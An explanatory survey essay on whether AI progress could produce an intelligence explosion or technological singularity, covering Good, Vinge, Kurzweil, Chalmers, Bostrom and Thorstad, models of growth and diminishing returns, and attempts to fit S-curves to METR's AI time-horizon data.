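# Does artificial intelligence lead to a singularity? AI progress and runaway intelligence growth

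## What the singularity claim says, and the steps between AI progress and a singularity

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point at which machine intelligence, by improving itself, far exceeds human ability and changes human life in unpredictable ways. Most versions of the idea involve AI systems taking over AI research. At present, people direct the design of AI systems. If AI systems could do all of that work, each might build a better successor, and repeating this process might lead to runaway growth in capability. Mathematicians, philosophers and economists have debated this idea for more than sixty years. AI companies have joined the debate now that their own systems do part of the design work.

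AI can also improve without any of this happening. AI progress means only that AI systems can do more than before, whatever the cause or speed. It can come from bigger computers, more data or more researchers, and AI could surpass humans in one field after another at a steady pace. The dispute is over what else must be true for such progress to become runaway growth in intelligence.

### Good's argument

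The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" and that human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the "last invention" people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

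Most of Good's argument holds by definition, since a machine that beats people at everything intellectual also beats them at designing machines. But an intelligence explosion does not "unquestionably" follow. The process has to repeat, and the gains must not shrink too quickly. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes the repetition as implicit in Good's wording. If the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability and its successors score 110, 115, 117.5 and 118.75, each gain is half the size of the last. If that pattern continues, every machine designs a better one, but none ever reaches 120.

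Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quote Good's sentence as an example of the mistake. In their models, an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if there is a bottleneck, meaning a scarce input, such as experiments or data, that limits the whole process however plentiful the other inputs are.

Good's argument went through at least two versions before the famous passage of 1965. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that an "explosion" would "clearly occur" once people put a good enough machine to work on designing a better one. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, already used the word "unquestionably", but applied it to "an explosive development in science". A note explained that "explosive" meant far faster than ever before in any science, which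 is well short of growth without limit. Good also considered one way the argument could fail, which was a ceiling on machine intelligence. If there were one, Good wrote, the main hope of an explosive development would lie with specially bred men and women. Good thought it "odds on" that no ceiling existed. The 1965 passage is still confident, but it omits the condition that there be no ceiling.

In 1962, Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. The failed prediction counts against him as a forecaster but hardly weakens the argument, which is about what would happen if such a machine existed.

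### How "singularity" got its present meaning

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity grows beyond every finite limit, as 1/*x* does when *x* shrinks towards zero. Physicists borrowed the word for the centre of a black hole. Its use for human history goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann in the 1950s. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled him saying that accelerating technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race".

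The modern sense comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, who used the phrase "technological singularity" in a magazine article in 1983 and set out the idea at length ten years later. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) thought that von Neumann had still had ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, the essence of the singularity was the arrival of minds greater than human ones, after which "our models must be discarded". Vinge quoted Good and credited him with capturing the essence of the runaway, but Vinge's claim was different. He treated AI as only one of four routes to superhuman minds. In the other three, large computer networks might "wake up", people might merge with their computers closely enough to count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. He also put less emphasis on how fast machines would improve and more on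 how little anyone could foresee afterwards. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the word "singularity". Kurzweil (2005) defined it in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. Good's loop is a late stage in this account. In the questions and answers published with the book, human-level AI is "just the precursor", after which machine intelligence redesigns itself in ever quicker cycles until unenhanced people can no longer follow.

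Kurzweil's date of 2045 comes largely from extrapolating computer hardware trends and guessing how much machine computation would disrupt society, according to *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, AI Impacts' reconstruction of his reasoning. Good's argument doesn't depend on such a trend, so it would still hold if the trend failed. Kurzweil also says explicitly that growth rates will stay finite and will only look vertical to people living through them. His singularity, the best known in popular writing, is therefore not a singularity in the mathematical sense.

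### The shapes of growth

Vinge called the coming change "an exponential runaway". Many people treat those two words as near-synonyms, and small numbers show why they are not.

| Growth | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Adds 10 each year | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 |
| Exponential | Doubles each year | 10, 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 |
| Logistic (S-shaped) | Nearly doubles at first, then slows towards a ceiling of 1,000 | 10, 20, 39, 75, 139, 244, 393, 564, 721, 838, 912, 954 |
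| Super-exponential, always finite | Grows by 10%, then 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% | 100, 110, 132, 172, 240, 360 |
| Super-exponential, with a finite-time singularity | Doubles in 2 years, then in 1 year, then in 6 months, then in 3 months | 1 at the start, 2 at year 2, 4 at year 3, 8 at year 3½, 16 at year 3¾ |

Exponential growth surprises people because the amounts added keep rising. Kurzweil tells of a lake owner who sees lily pads covering less than 1 percent of the water, goes on holiday, and returns to find the whole lake covered. Seven doublings, a 128-fold increase, are enough to do this. Each doubling takes the same time, so the percentage growth rate stays constant. A record of exponential AI progress is therefore not by itself a sign that the progress has begun to speed itself up.

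The lily pads also stopped spreading when they ran out of lake. Growth that levels off at a limit in this way is logistic, and its early figures are almost the same as those of exponential growth (10, 20, 39, 75 against 10, 20, 40, 80). A short record of fast growth cannot show whether there is a limit ahead, so the comparison with biological populations has to include what sets the limit.

Growth is super-exponential when the percentage rate itself keeps rising, but such growth need not reach infinity in a finite time. If yearly growth is 10%, then 20%, then 30% and so on, the total eventually outpaces every exponential but is still finite on every date. The halving series in the table's last row does reach infinity in a finite time. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1985 as a toy model of AI that speeds up its own hardware. When computers double in speed, the digital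 researchers running on them also work twice as fast and need half the time for the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on, for a total of four years. Infinitely many doublings fit into that span, so the model has no finite value at year 4.

The important difference between these cases is how long each full round of improvement takes, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the generation time. In the halving series, the generation time gets shorter with every round, with no lower limit.

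### Five claims between progress and a singularity

The argument that AI progress leads to a singularity depends on at least five claims, and each claim after the first needs a premise that the previous one does not contain.

1. **AI keeps improving.**
2. **AI matches people at AI research.** This adds that the abilities which improve include the ones research depends on, among them judging which problems are worth the effort.
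3. **AI speeds up AI research.** This adds that laboratories put the AI to work, and that research was short of the kind of labour AI provides.
4. **The speed-up becomes a self-sustaining acceleration.** This adds that each improvement raises the percentage rate of further improvement, even with no more chips and no more people.
5. **Growth approaches a finite-time singularity.** This adds that the time for each round shrinks towards zero, and shrinks fast enough.

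Chess shows how AI can keep improving without matching people at AI research. A chess program beat the world champion in 1997, and chess programs went on to outclass every human player, but none can design a chess program. The general-purpose systems of 2026 are far broader, so the doubt is now about their research judgement. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report from the in-house institute of the AI company Anthropic, includes a scenario in which more computing power and data do not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. AI would then keep improving as an assistant, but people would still have to choose the direction of research. Anthropic thinks this scenario is unlikely.

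Even if AI matches people at research, research may not speed up. Cunningham and colleagues note that people might keep doing jobs that AI could do, because of regulation or slow adoption. A shortage of another input, such as computing power, would also prevent a speedup. Suppose a laboratory's chips can run 100 large experiments a month, and its staff already have 1,000 ideas worth testing. If the laboratory added 10,000 AI researchers who were as good as the existing staff but no better at predicting which ideas will work, they would mostly add to the ideas waiting to be tested.

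Research can also speed up before AI equals people at all of it. In the same report, Anthropic described AI that was already accelerating the company's work but still had large gaps in its judgement about goals. A measured speed-up therefore doesn't prove that AI has caught up with people.

AI can greatly speed up progress without starting a self-sustaining acceleration, in which the growth rate keeps rising. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of AI that makes everything go ten times faster, so that each year brings a decade of human-only progress. If capability used to double every year, it would now double about every five weeks. The growth rate would jump once and then stay constant, though the paper warns that this alone could be dangerous.

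Cunningham and colleagues define that condition as a technology growing at a higher percentage rate when its level is higher, with outside inputs (the number of human researchers and the stock of computing power) held constant. The acceleration then sustains itself. Holding inputs constant matters because AI companies have been adding chips and staff all along, and progress that speeds up because of a larger budget does not meet the definition. A technology that meets the definition at one point may not meet it later, since a bottleneck can appear.

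A self-sustaining acceleration can also stop short of a finite-time singularity. If nobody, human or machine, can design, train and test a new system in less than a month, the doublings in the earlier halving series take 24 months, 12, 6, 3 and 1½, and then one month each. The growth rate rises 24-fold and then stays constant. Capability then multiplies about 4,000-fold a year, which most people would call an explosion, but it never becomes infinite.

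The last claim may not matter in practice. The Forethought paper expresses uncertainty about whether anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. Researchers who use such models usually expect them to stop fitting before the critical date, and the open question is how far AI would have advanced when they do.

A measure of AI performance can become infinite while little else changes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of the average time a system runs between mistakes on some set of tasks. This time becomes infinite when reliability reaches 100 percent, though the system may be no better at anything else. A finite-time singularity in one measure is therefore neither necessary for a technological singularity, as Kurzweil's version shows, nor sufficient for one.

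### Two terms that authors use differently

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) in the 2000s. Its meanings now range from the trivial to the extreme. Cunningham and colleagues observe that the loosest definition covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which includes almost every technology since the first tools.

Anthropic used the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) in two ways within weeks. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw early signs of AI helping to speed up AI research and called that process recursive self-improvement. In June, Anthropic reserved the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and wrote "We are not there yet". *RSI Is the New AGI*, an overview from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes OpenAI as seeing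 "early signs" of RSI in its current systems, using the term in the looser sense. These statements do not conflict, because early signs that AI speeds up research leave open whether the speed-up sustains itself.

The meaning of "intelligence explosion" varies just as much. Cunningham and colleagues use the term only when capabilities go to infinity in finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses it for several kinds of rapid growth in capabilities, only some of which involve a singularity. An economist may therefore doubt an intelligence explosion in the narrow sense but still expect one in the broad sense.

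From here on, "recursive self-improvement" means AI doing some or all of the work of making better AI. An "intelligence explosion" is a self-sustaining acceleration that quickly carries AI far beyond human ability, whether or not the mathematics contains a singularity. A "software intelligence explosion" is one that comes from better software alone, on a fixed stock of chips. "Finite-time singularity" refers only to a feature of a mathematical model, and "technological singularity" only to the historical claim about human life. Where an author uses one of these terms differently, the difference is noted.

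## Philosophical arguments that human-level AI would lead to an intelligence explosion

Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could build better machines, but he gave no reason why the gains should stay large from one machine to the next. The philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom each tried to give one. Chalmers set out the argument in numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise fails. Bostrom expressed the speed of improvement as design effort divided by the difficulty of improvement. The philosopher David Thorstad has replied to both.

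### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He judges intelligence by behaviour alone, so the argument doesn't depend on whether machines are conscious. He also uses "singularity" for any intelligence explosion that works through Good's mechanism, whether or not anything becomes infinite. The argument has three premises:

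1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, which Chalmers considers cautious.

Chalmers gives two reasons to expect human-level AI. One is that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should manage it faster. Carl Shulman and Bostrom objected that intelligence may have evolved only through extraordinary luck, since any observers would find that it had evolved on their own planet, however unlikely that was. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, a later response to critics, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary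 role because of such doubts.

The step from human-level AI to AI that exceeds human level (AI+) depends on how people build the first human-level system. Chalmers argues that they will probably use an "extendible" method, one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Brain simulation is not clearly extendible, because a more accurate simulation of an average brain would still produce an average mind. Machine learning is extendible because engineers can improve the learning algorithm and train for longer. The step to AI+ requires only a modest improvement on human ability. It would fail if human intelligence were already at a peak, or if people could create systems that matched human intelligence but none that exceeded it. Chalmers finds neither possibility very plausible.

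### The proportionality thesis

The argument depends mostly on the step from AI+ to AI++, which Chalmers defends by mathematical induction. If human designers at level 100 build a machine at level 110, the difference, δ (delta), is 10. If every machine can build a successor at least δ more intelligent than itself, the next machines reach at least 120, 130 and 140, and the series eventually passes any given level.

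The induction works only if every machine can do this. Chalmers therefore assumes that skill at designing intelligent systems rises in proportion to intelligence (the proportionality thesis). A machine that is 10% more intelligent than its designer can then design a machine 10% more intelligent than itself.

The thesis only has to hold until machines reach superintelligence. If that means a hundred times human intelligence, 49 successive gains of 10% are enough. The thesis also only has to hold for one type of machine, as long as people can build that type and its machines can keep building more of the same type.

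Even so, the thesis does not specify how long each step would take. If each of the 49 machines took two years to produce its successor, the series would last 98 years. Growth would then be exponential, at a constant percentage rate, rather than a self-sustaining acceleration. To argue that superintelligence would come "soon after" AI+, Chalmers adds that these machines would run on hardware much faster than the brain, so each round would probably take much less time than the step from people to AI+.

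He also offers a version for readers who doubt that "intelligence" is a single measurable thing. It requires an ability, such as programming, that makes a system better at building other systems with more of that ability. That ability must also be linked to others that people care about, such as scientific reasoning. If the link holds, an explosion in programming ability brings an explosion in scientific ability.

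That link has become more important now that, as Reed (2026) observes in *The Goodhart Singularity*, AI companies have converged on targeting coding and AI research. Reed writes that almost the default story of AI progress is that automated AI research leads to superintelligence in every domain. Chalmers calls the strength of such links "a substantive open question", though he suspects that enough of them hold to make any explosion interesting.

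### Defeaters

Chalmers attaches the words "absent defeaters" to every premise. A defeater is anything that prevents people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war, a legal ban, or a machine's decision not to build its successor. Chalmers considers a lack of motivation, or active prevention, the most likely defeater.

Chalmers also lists shortages of energy and money. His conclusion is weaker than it looks because it covers only a world in which no such shortage intervenes. If a lack of chips prevented an explosion, his argument could still be sound. He concedes in a footnote that a severe shortage might instead mean that the ability was never there. The argument therefore leaves open whether bottlenecks will actually prevent an explosion.

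### When each gain is smaller than the last

Chalmers himself thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious threat to the proportionality thesis. In his example, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then a 2.5% gain, and so on. Starting from 100, the machines reach 110, 115.5, 118.4, 119.9 and 120.6. They never stop improving, but they never get past a limit just above 121, much as the machines in the earlier example never reach 120. In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), Roman Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Toby Walsh making the same point, that a system might improve itself an infinite number of times while its total improvement stays bounded.

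Gains that shrink more slowly lead to very different results:

| Gain of each machine over the last | First gains | Result, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | Passes 10,000 at the 49th machine |
| Nine-tenths of the previous gain | 10%, 9%, 8.1%, 7.3% | Levels off near 265 |
| Half the previous gain | 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% | Levels off near 121 |
| 10% divided by the machine's place in the series | 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% | Never levels off, but needs more than 600 machines to double |

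In every row, each machine builds a better one, but two of the four series level off. Shrinking gains don't always lead to a limit, as the last row shows. The last two rows begin with the same two gains, so we might not be able to tell from the first few rounds of self-improvement which pattern holds.

Faster rounds of self-improvement do not stop the gains from levelling off. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* states as a theorem that a finite-time singularity requires the times per round to add up to a finite total and the gains to add up to infinity. If each gain were half the previous one, machines that redesigned themselves every second would only reach 121 sooner.

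The AI researcher Drew McDermott raised the shrinking series against Chalmers in a journal symposium on the 2010 paper. Chalmers answered that his definitions rule it out, because each machine in his series must beat the last by at least δ. This is correct, but it defends only the logic of the induction. The proportionality thesis has to establish that real machines would keep achieving that minimum step, and Chalmers admits he has no knockdown argument for it. He was mildly disappointed that none of the symposium's 26 contributions focused on the thesis, since he thinks the success of his argument may largely depend on it.

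Chalmers also passes on a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences. A "superteacher" is someone who surpasses every existing teacher at all teaching activities, including training teachers. A superteacher could therefore train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow, yet nobody expects one. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who teach 10% better, and that the limits of the brain may force diminishing returns. A defender of the intelligence explosion has to show that designing AI is different from teaching in this respect.

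If intelligence did level off, Chalmers would base his argument on speed and numbers instead. He imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. Such a being might be no more intelligent than they were, but its effects would be close to those of a superintelligence. This argument does not depend on the proportionality thesis, but it requires enough hardware to run such a being.

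### Bostrom's effort and difficulty

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treats improvement as a continuous process in which a system's intelligence rises at a rate equal to "optimization power" divided by "recalcitrance". Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality, and recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. An intelligence explosion occurs if optimization power is high while recalcitrance stays low.

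Once a system does most of its own design work, its effort grows with its intelligence. The outcome then depends on what happens to the difficulty. Suppose intelligence rises from 1 to 2 to 4 and design effort rises with it:

| Difficulty each time intelligence doubles | Speed of improvement at levels 1, 2 and 4 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 1, 1, 1 | Linear |
| Stays the same | 1, 2, 4 | Exponential |
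| Halves | 1, 4, 16 | Super-exponential, with a finite-time singularity |

Bostrom's example uses the last row. According to *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024), intelligence in this example doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. These figures follow if the system's intelligence had been doubling every 18 months under constant outside effort, and if time is measured from when the system supplies half of the total effort.

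Bostrom appeals to the history of computing to explain why difficulty would fall. Suppose a system's capacity doubles every 18 months under constant effort. Going from 2 to 4 units takes the same amount of work as going from 1 to 2 but adds twice as much capacity, so the effort per unit has halved. Bostrom regards an 18-month doubling as roughly in line with the combined effect of software advances and Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

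Bostrom also describes several ways improvement might suddenly become easier. Engineers could simplify the first working brain simulation, give a system far more knowledge, or run it on more hardware. A single insight might supply the one piece a program lacked. Or a system might cross a threshold of general reasoning that lets it work on its own design. He concludes that the move to superintelligence would very probably take between minutes and years.

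### Thorstad's reasons to expect growth to slow

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes that their intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude greater than people's. Even if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold.

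Thorstad's main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back, where the easy fish go first and each later catch takes longer. He argues that the difficulty comes from the problem, not the researcher, so handing the work to AI doesn't remove it. He adds, correctly, that even a small decline in the gain from each round becomes large over many rounds. If machines start with a 10% gain and each gain is 98% of the last, intelligence levels off at about 130 times its starting value, just enough for a hundredfold rise. At 97%, it levels off at about 26 times.

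A second worry is bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process became instantaneous and the remaining tenth could not speed up, the whole process would run only ten times faster. Improving hardware also involves mining, building factories and generating power, and Thorstad thinks it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Physical limits, such as the heat a chip can withstand, would rule out some ways of improving hardware.

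Thorstad also doubts that intelligence keeps pace with the fastest-growing quantities, such as computing power. He points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains on measures such as chess ratings. If intelligence behaves the same way, its exponential growth would require super-exponential growth in computing power.

Thorstad argues that defenders of the intelligence explosion hypothesis need strong arguments to outweigh these reasons for doubt, and that Chalmers and Bostrom don't provide them. The reasons aren't meant to show that an intelligence explosion is impossible.

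### Turing and Moore's law

Chalmers gives brief evidence for the proportionality thesis. He writes that the computing pioneer Alan Turing seems to have differed relatively little from an average person in design ability, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed "nothing of importance". If small differences in ability produce such large differences in results, a 10% gain in ability might lead to a next gain of well over 10%.

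Thorstad calls this the observational argument and replies that it rests on one observation, and a single point cannot show that a curve keeps rising. The observation also comes from the early days of computing, before anyone had made the easiest improvements, so a sceptic can accept that returns were high in Turing's day and still expect them to fall later.

Thorstad also argues that Chalmers switches between intelligence and design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing, yet they could not design what he designed. Replacing "intelligence" with "design ability" throughout doesn't help, because it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, or that the gap between Turing and an average person was small. These objections succeed against the example, which shows that a gifted designer can achieve a lot but not that the resulting design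 becomes a better designer. They leave open whether the proportionality thesis is true of modern AI systems, which can write programs.

Thorstad argues that most of the improvements Bostrom imagines are plausible but too limited to cause an intelligence explosion. For example, engineers may well improve the first brain simulation quickly, but Bostrom concedes that diminishing returns might soon follow. Thorstad argues that the scenarios involving a single insight or a reasoning threshold merely restate the hope that an explosion will occur.

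Thorstad replies that the effort behind Moore's law was not constant, citing an estimate that the research needed for each doubling rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. But Bostrom defines difficulty as effort per unit gained, not per doubling. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times over those 43 years, so a late doubling added roughly two million times as many transistors as an early one. Since it took only 18 times the effort, effort per transistor fell about 100,000-fold. If intelligence rose in step with transistor counts, Bostrom's fraction would still lead to a finite-time singularity with Thorstad's correction.

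Thorstad's stronger point is that intelligence has not risen in proportion to transistor counts. If each doubling of the hardware adds only a fixed amount of intelligence, the effort per unit of intelligence has risen eighteen-fold, and Bostrom's model doesn't produce even exponential growth. The same history of chips therefore supports either philosopher, depending on what counts as a unit of intelligence. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), an earlier critique of Bostrom, notes that he never defines intelligence in a quantifiable way. Chalmers similarly acknowledged that if the induction in his own argument succeeds on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, perhaps a logarithmic one. He asked only that the scale match ordinary intuitions about who is far more intelligent than whom.

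### Replies to Thorstad

Much of the debate over Thorstad's paper took place on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people worry about risks from advanced AI. Under Riley Harris's summary of the paper, one commenter objected that economic models can produce accelerating growth even when ideas become much harder to find. For example, if each doubling of AI capability takes 50% more research than the last but also doubles how fast AI systems can do research, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. If each doubling instead took three times as much research as the last, it would take 1.5 times as long, so falling research productivity is compatible with either faster or slower doublings.

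Thorstad agreed that diminishing returns are not a decisive obstacle, since one can always assume stronger growth to offset them. He had presented them as one of five reasons for doubt, which a good argument could overcome. He also said that he was writing about the technological singularity and left the economic one to professional economists. That distinction is hard to maintain, because the models in question describe how research produces better technology.

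In the discussion under Nicholas Kruus's *Summary* of the paper, another commenter proposed an argument that doesn't require measuring intelligence. If investment lowers the cost of a year's worth of AI research labour quickly enough, the total amount of research could grow faster and faster. AI would then supply orders of magnitude more intellectual work than people do, which the commenter thought was enough for most practical purposes, even though it wouldn't prove that any single machine is orders of magnitude more intelligent than a person. This is a better argument than Turing's, because researchers can estimate both the amount of labour and its results.

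In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) tried to make such an estimate. They compared the pace of software progress with the growth of the research effort behind it, and concluded that feedback from automated research probably could outweigh diminishing returns. Their report offers the kind of evidence that Thorstad found missing in Chalmers and Bostrom, though they didn't write it as a reply to him. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI that replaces human researchers to bring something like a century of technological progress in a decade, even without a loop of self-improvement. If they are right, the world could change very quickly even if the proportionality thesis is false.

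Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks drew two objections on the forum. One commenter noted that AI became superhuman at chess and Go despite bottlenecks, so the argument seemed to prove too much. These examples show that bottlenecks need not keep machines below the human level, but not that progress speeds up once machines have passed it. The other objection was that AI developers can replace a scarce input with another. If data runs short, they can design algorithms that learn from less of it, or use computing power to generate more. A shortage then slows progress without halting it, though experiments and fitted models are needed to determine how far such substitution can go.

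In another exchange, a commenter under *Summary* questioned the word "sustained", not seeing why an intelligence explosion would have to last more than a few days. Thorstad answered that a short burst would resemble the growth of the human population from 1800 to 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. The commenter replied that the break would come when people stopped being the most intelligent agents in the world, regardless of how growth continued afterwards. This view is closer to Vinge's idea of a singularity, and it doesn't require growth to accelerate.

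### Who has to prove what

Chalmers says that opponents should specify where the argument fails, whether through a limit on intelligence, diminishing returns, a missing link between abilities or a defeater, and that proponents should show that nothing of this kind will get in the way. He claims to have made only a prima facie case for an intelligence explosion, but he thinks this is enough reason to take the possibility very seriously.

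Thorstad places the burden of proof on proponents of an intelligence explosion. He considers sustained accelerating growth an extraordinary claim, meaning one that is improbable before considering the evidence for it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites Thorstad and calls sustained hyperbolic growth, which would reach a singularity in finite time, "a strong assumption". But the paper also identifies recursive self-improvement as the one factor that could greatly speed up the growth of AI capabilities and, in principle, make it super-exponential.

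Some of Thorstad's critics reject his starting point. One argued that economic growth has sped up over most of human history, so a further acceleration would continue an old pattern. Thorstad replied that the economy had moved from slower to faster kinds of growth, but that growth had not accelerated during any of these periods. Another critic asked what evidence, short of an intelligence explosion, would persuade Thorstad.

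The evidence needed depends on the claim. Bostrom's thousandfold rise in 18 months requires difficulty to keep falling through ten doublings in a row, and neither Turing nor Moore's law shows that it would. The claim that automated research would speed up AI progress for two or three doublings needs much less evidence. But a sceptic who predicts no acceleration at all also has to support, with measurements, a claim about how quickly research gets harder.

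## The comparison with biological populations, and whether intelligence has a ceiling

Some sceptics base their argument on how living things grow rather than on measurements of how hard research is. Bacteria in a dish keep doubling while food and space last, then slow and stop as the dish fills. These sceptics argue that every real case of exponential growth eventually meets a limit of this kind, so AI will level off too.

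AI may well level off eventually, as biological populations do, but this doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, because AI could pass far beyond human ability first. The comparison counts against an explosion only if the ceiling is close to where AI already is and AI cannot raise it.

### The logistic equation

Biologists describe a population with limited resources by the logistic equation:

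dX/dt = rX(1 − X/K)

X is the size of the population and dX/dt is how fast it is growing. K is the ceiling, or carrying capacity, and r is the percentage rate at which the population would grow if resources were unlimited. The bracket is the fraction of the ceiling still unused. While X is tiny compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. When X reaches K, the bracket is 0 and growth stops.

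A population at 5% of its ceiling has 95% of its room left, so it grows only 5% more slowly than an exponential. This makes the ceiling very hard to find from early data. Suppose two colonies of bacteria would each grow by 10% an hour with unlimited food. One is at 5% of its ceiling and grows by 9.5% an hour, while the other is at 0.5% and grows by 9.95%. A small counting error would hide the difference, yet the first colony can still grow 20-fold and the second 200-fold.

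### Modis's S-curves

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis argued against Kurzweil that every natural growth process that looks exponential is really the start of an S-curve. One of his examples is cumulative US oil production. An exponential curve fits the data from 1859 to 1951 about as well as an S-shaped logistic curve does, but the later data follow the logistic curve.

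Modis also estimated how much growth is left in a trend that looks exponential today. When a logistic curve has reached 13% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is 15% higher, which he thinks is too large a gap to overlook. He concludes that a trend that still looks exponential must be below 13% of its ceiling. He also thinks it must be above 10%, because a process that has achieved less than a tenth of its potential can't have a serious effect on society. If both limits hold, any such trend has only a seven- to tenfold increase left.

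The lower limit is the weak point. The effect of a process depends on its actual size, not on what fraction of its final size it has reached. A redwood that will grow to 100 metres is already taller than a person at 2% of its final height, and too big for a rabbit to threaten. Without the lower limit, the remaining growth could be a factor of seven or of seven million.

Modis's two fits to world population show how hard it is to estimate a ceiling from early data. Using figures from 1900 to 2009, he got a ceiling of roughly 10 billion people. Using figures from the year 0 to 2000, he got 1.75 trillion, give or take up to 75%. Even the bottom of that range is some forty times higher than the first ceiling. Modis suggests that the twentieth-century curve may be one step in a longer series. That is possible, but it would mean that we can infer little about the next ceiling from the current one.

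His forecasts have a mixed record. He fitted an S-curve to data up to 1988 and predicted that AIDS would level off at 2.3% of all deaths in the United States. Later figures matched this, though many experts had expected far worse. But he also expected Internet use outside the United States and the European Union to reach a ceiling of 33% within ten years, followed by a lull before any new wave. There was no lull, and more than two-thirds of the world's people are now online. The AIDS curve was nearly complete six years after his data ended, so his data covered a good part of it, but he had much less of the Internet curve.

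### Looking for the ceiling in AI data

Researchers have repeated this exercise with AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates each model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found that time horizons had grown exponentially since 2019.

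Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's results for 15 leading models and found that its turning point was 6 June 2025. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its turning point. OpenAI's GPT-5, released two months later, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so the fit implied a ceiling of less than five hours.

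The next models exceeded the implied ceiling. METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released the same month the paper appeared. The measurement was very noisy, with a range from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*), but even the bottom of that range is above the ceiling. By May 2026 the best estimate was about 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considers its current tasks unreliable.

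Ge and colleagues did not offer the curve as a firm forecast, and wrote that data alone could not rule out either continued exponential growth or a plateau. They also proposed a second model, which multiplies an S-curve for basic language ability by another for step-by-step reasoning. Results from the first half of 2026 hardly test this model, because its growth stays close to METR's exponential trend until about July 2026. After that, growth levels off unless another breakthrough arrives.

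A reanalysis of the same data, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, compared four curves: an exponential, a steeper curve, one that could be either steeper or shallower than an exponential, and one with a ceiling. All four fitted about equally well. For the three without a ceiling, the average date for reaching tasks that take a person a month falls between late 2027 and late 2028, while the curve with a ceiling almost never reaches them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also says that the data can't settle the question. It does not fit logistic curves, which level off, because with only the left side of the curve to go on, tiny changes in the data produce "wildly different asymptotes".

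*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay, accepts that all exponentials eventually bend but objects to assuming that they bend just when someone analyses them. It draws a comparison with solar power, where the *World Energy Outlook* expected new installations to level off year after year, but they kept growing at the same rate.

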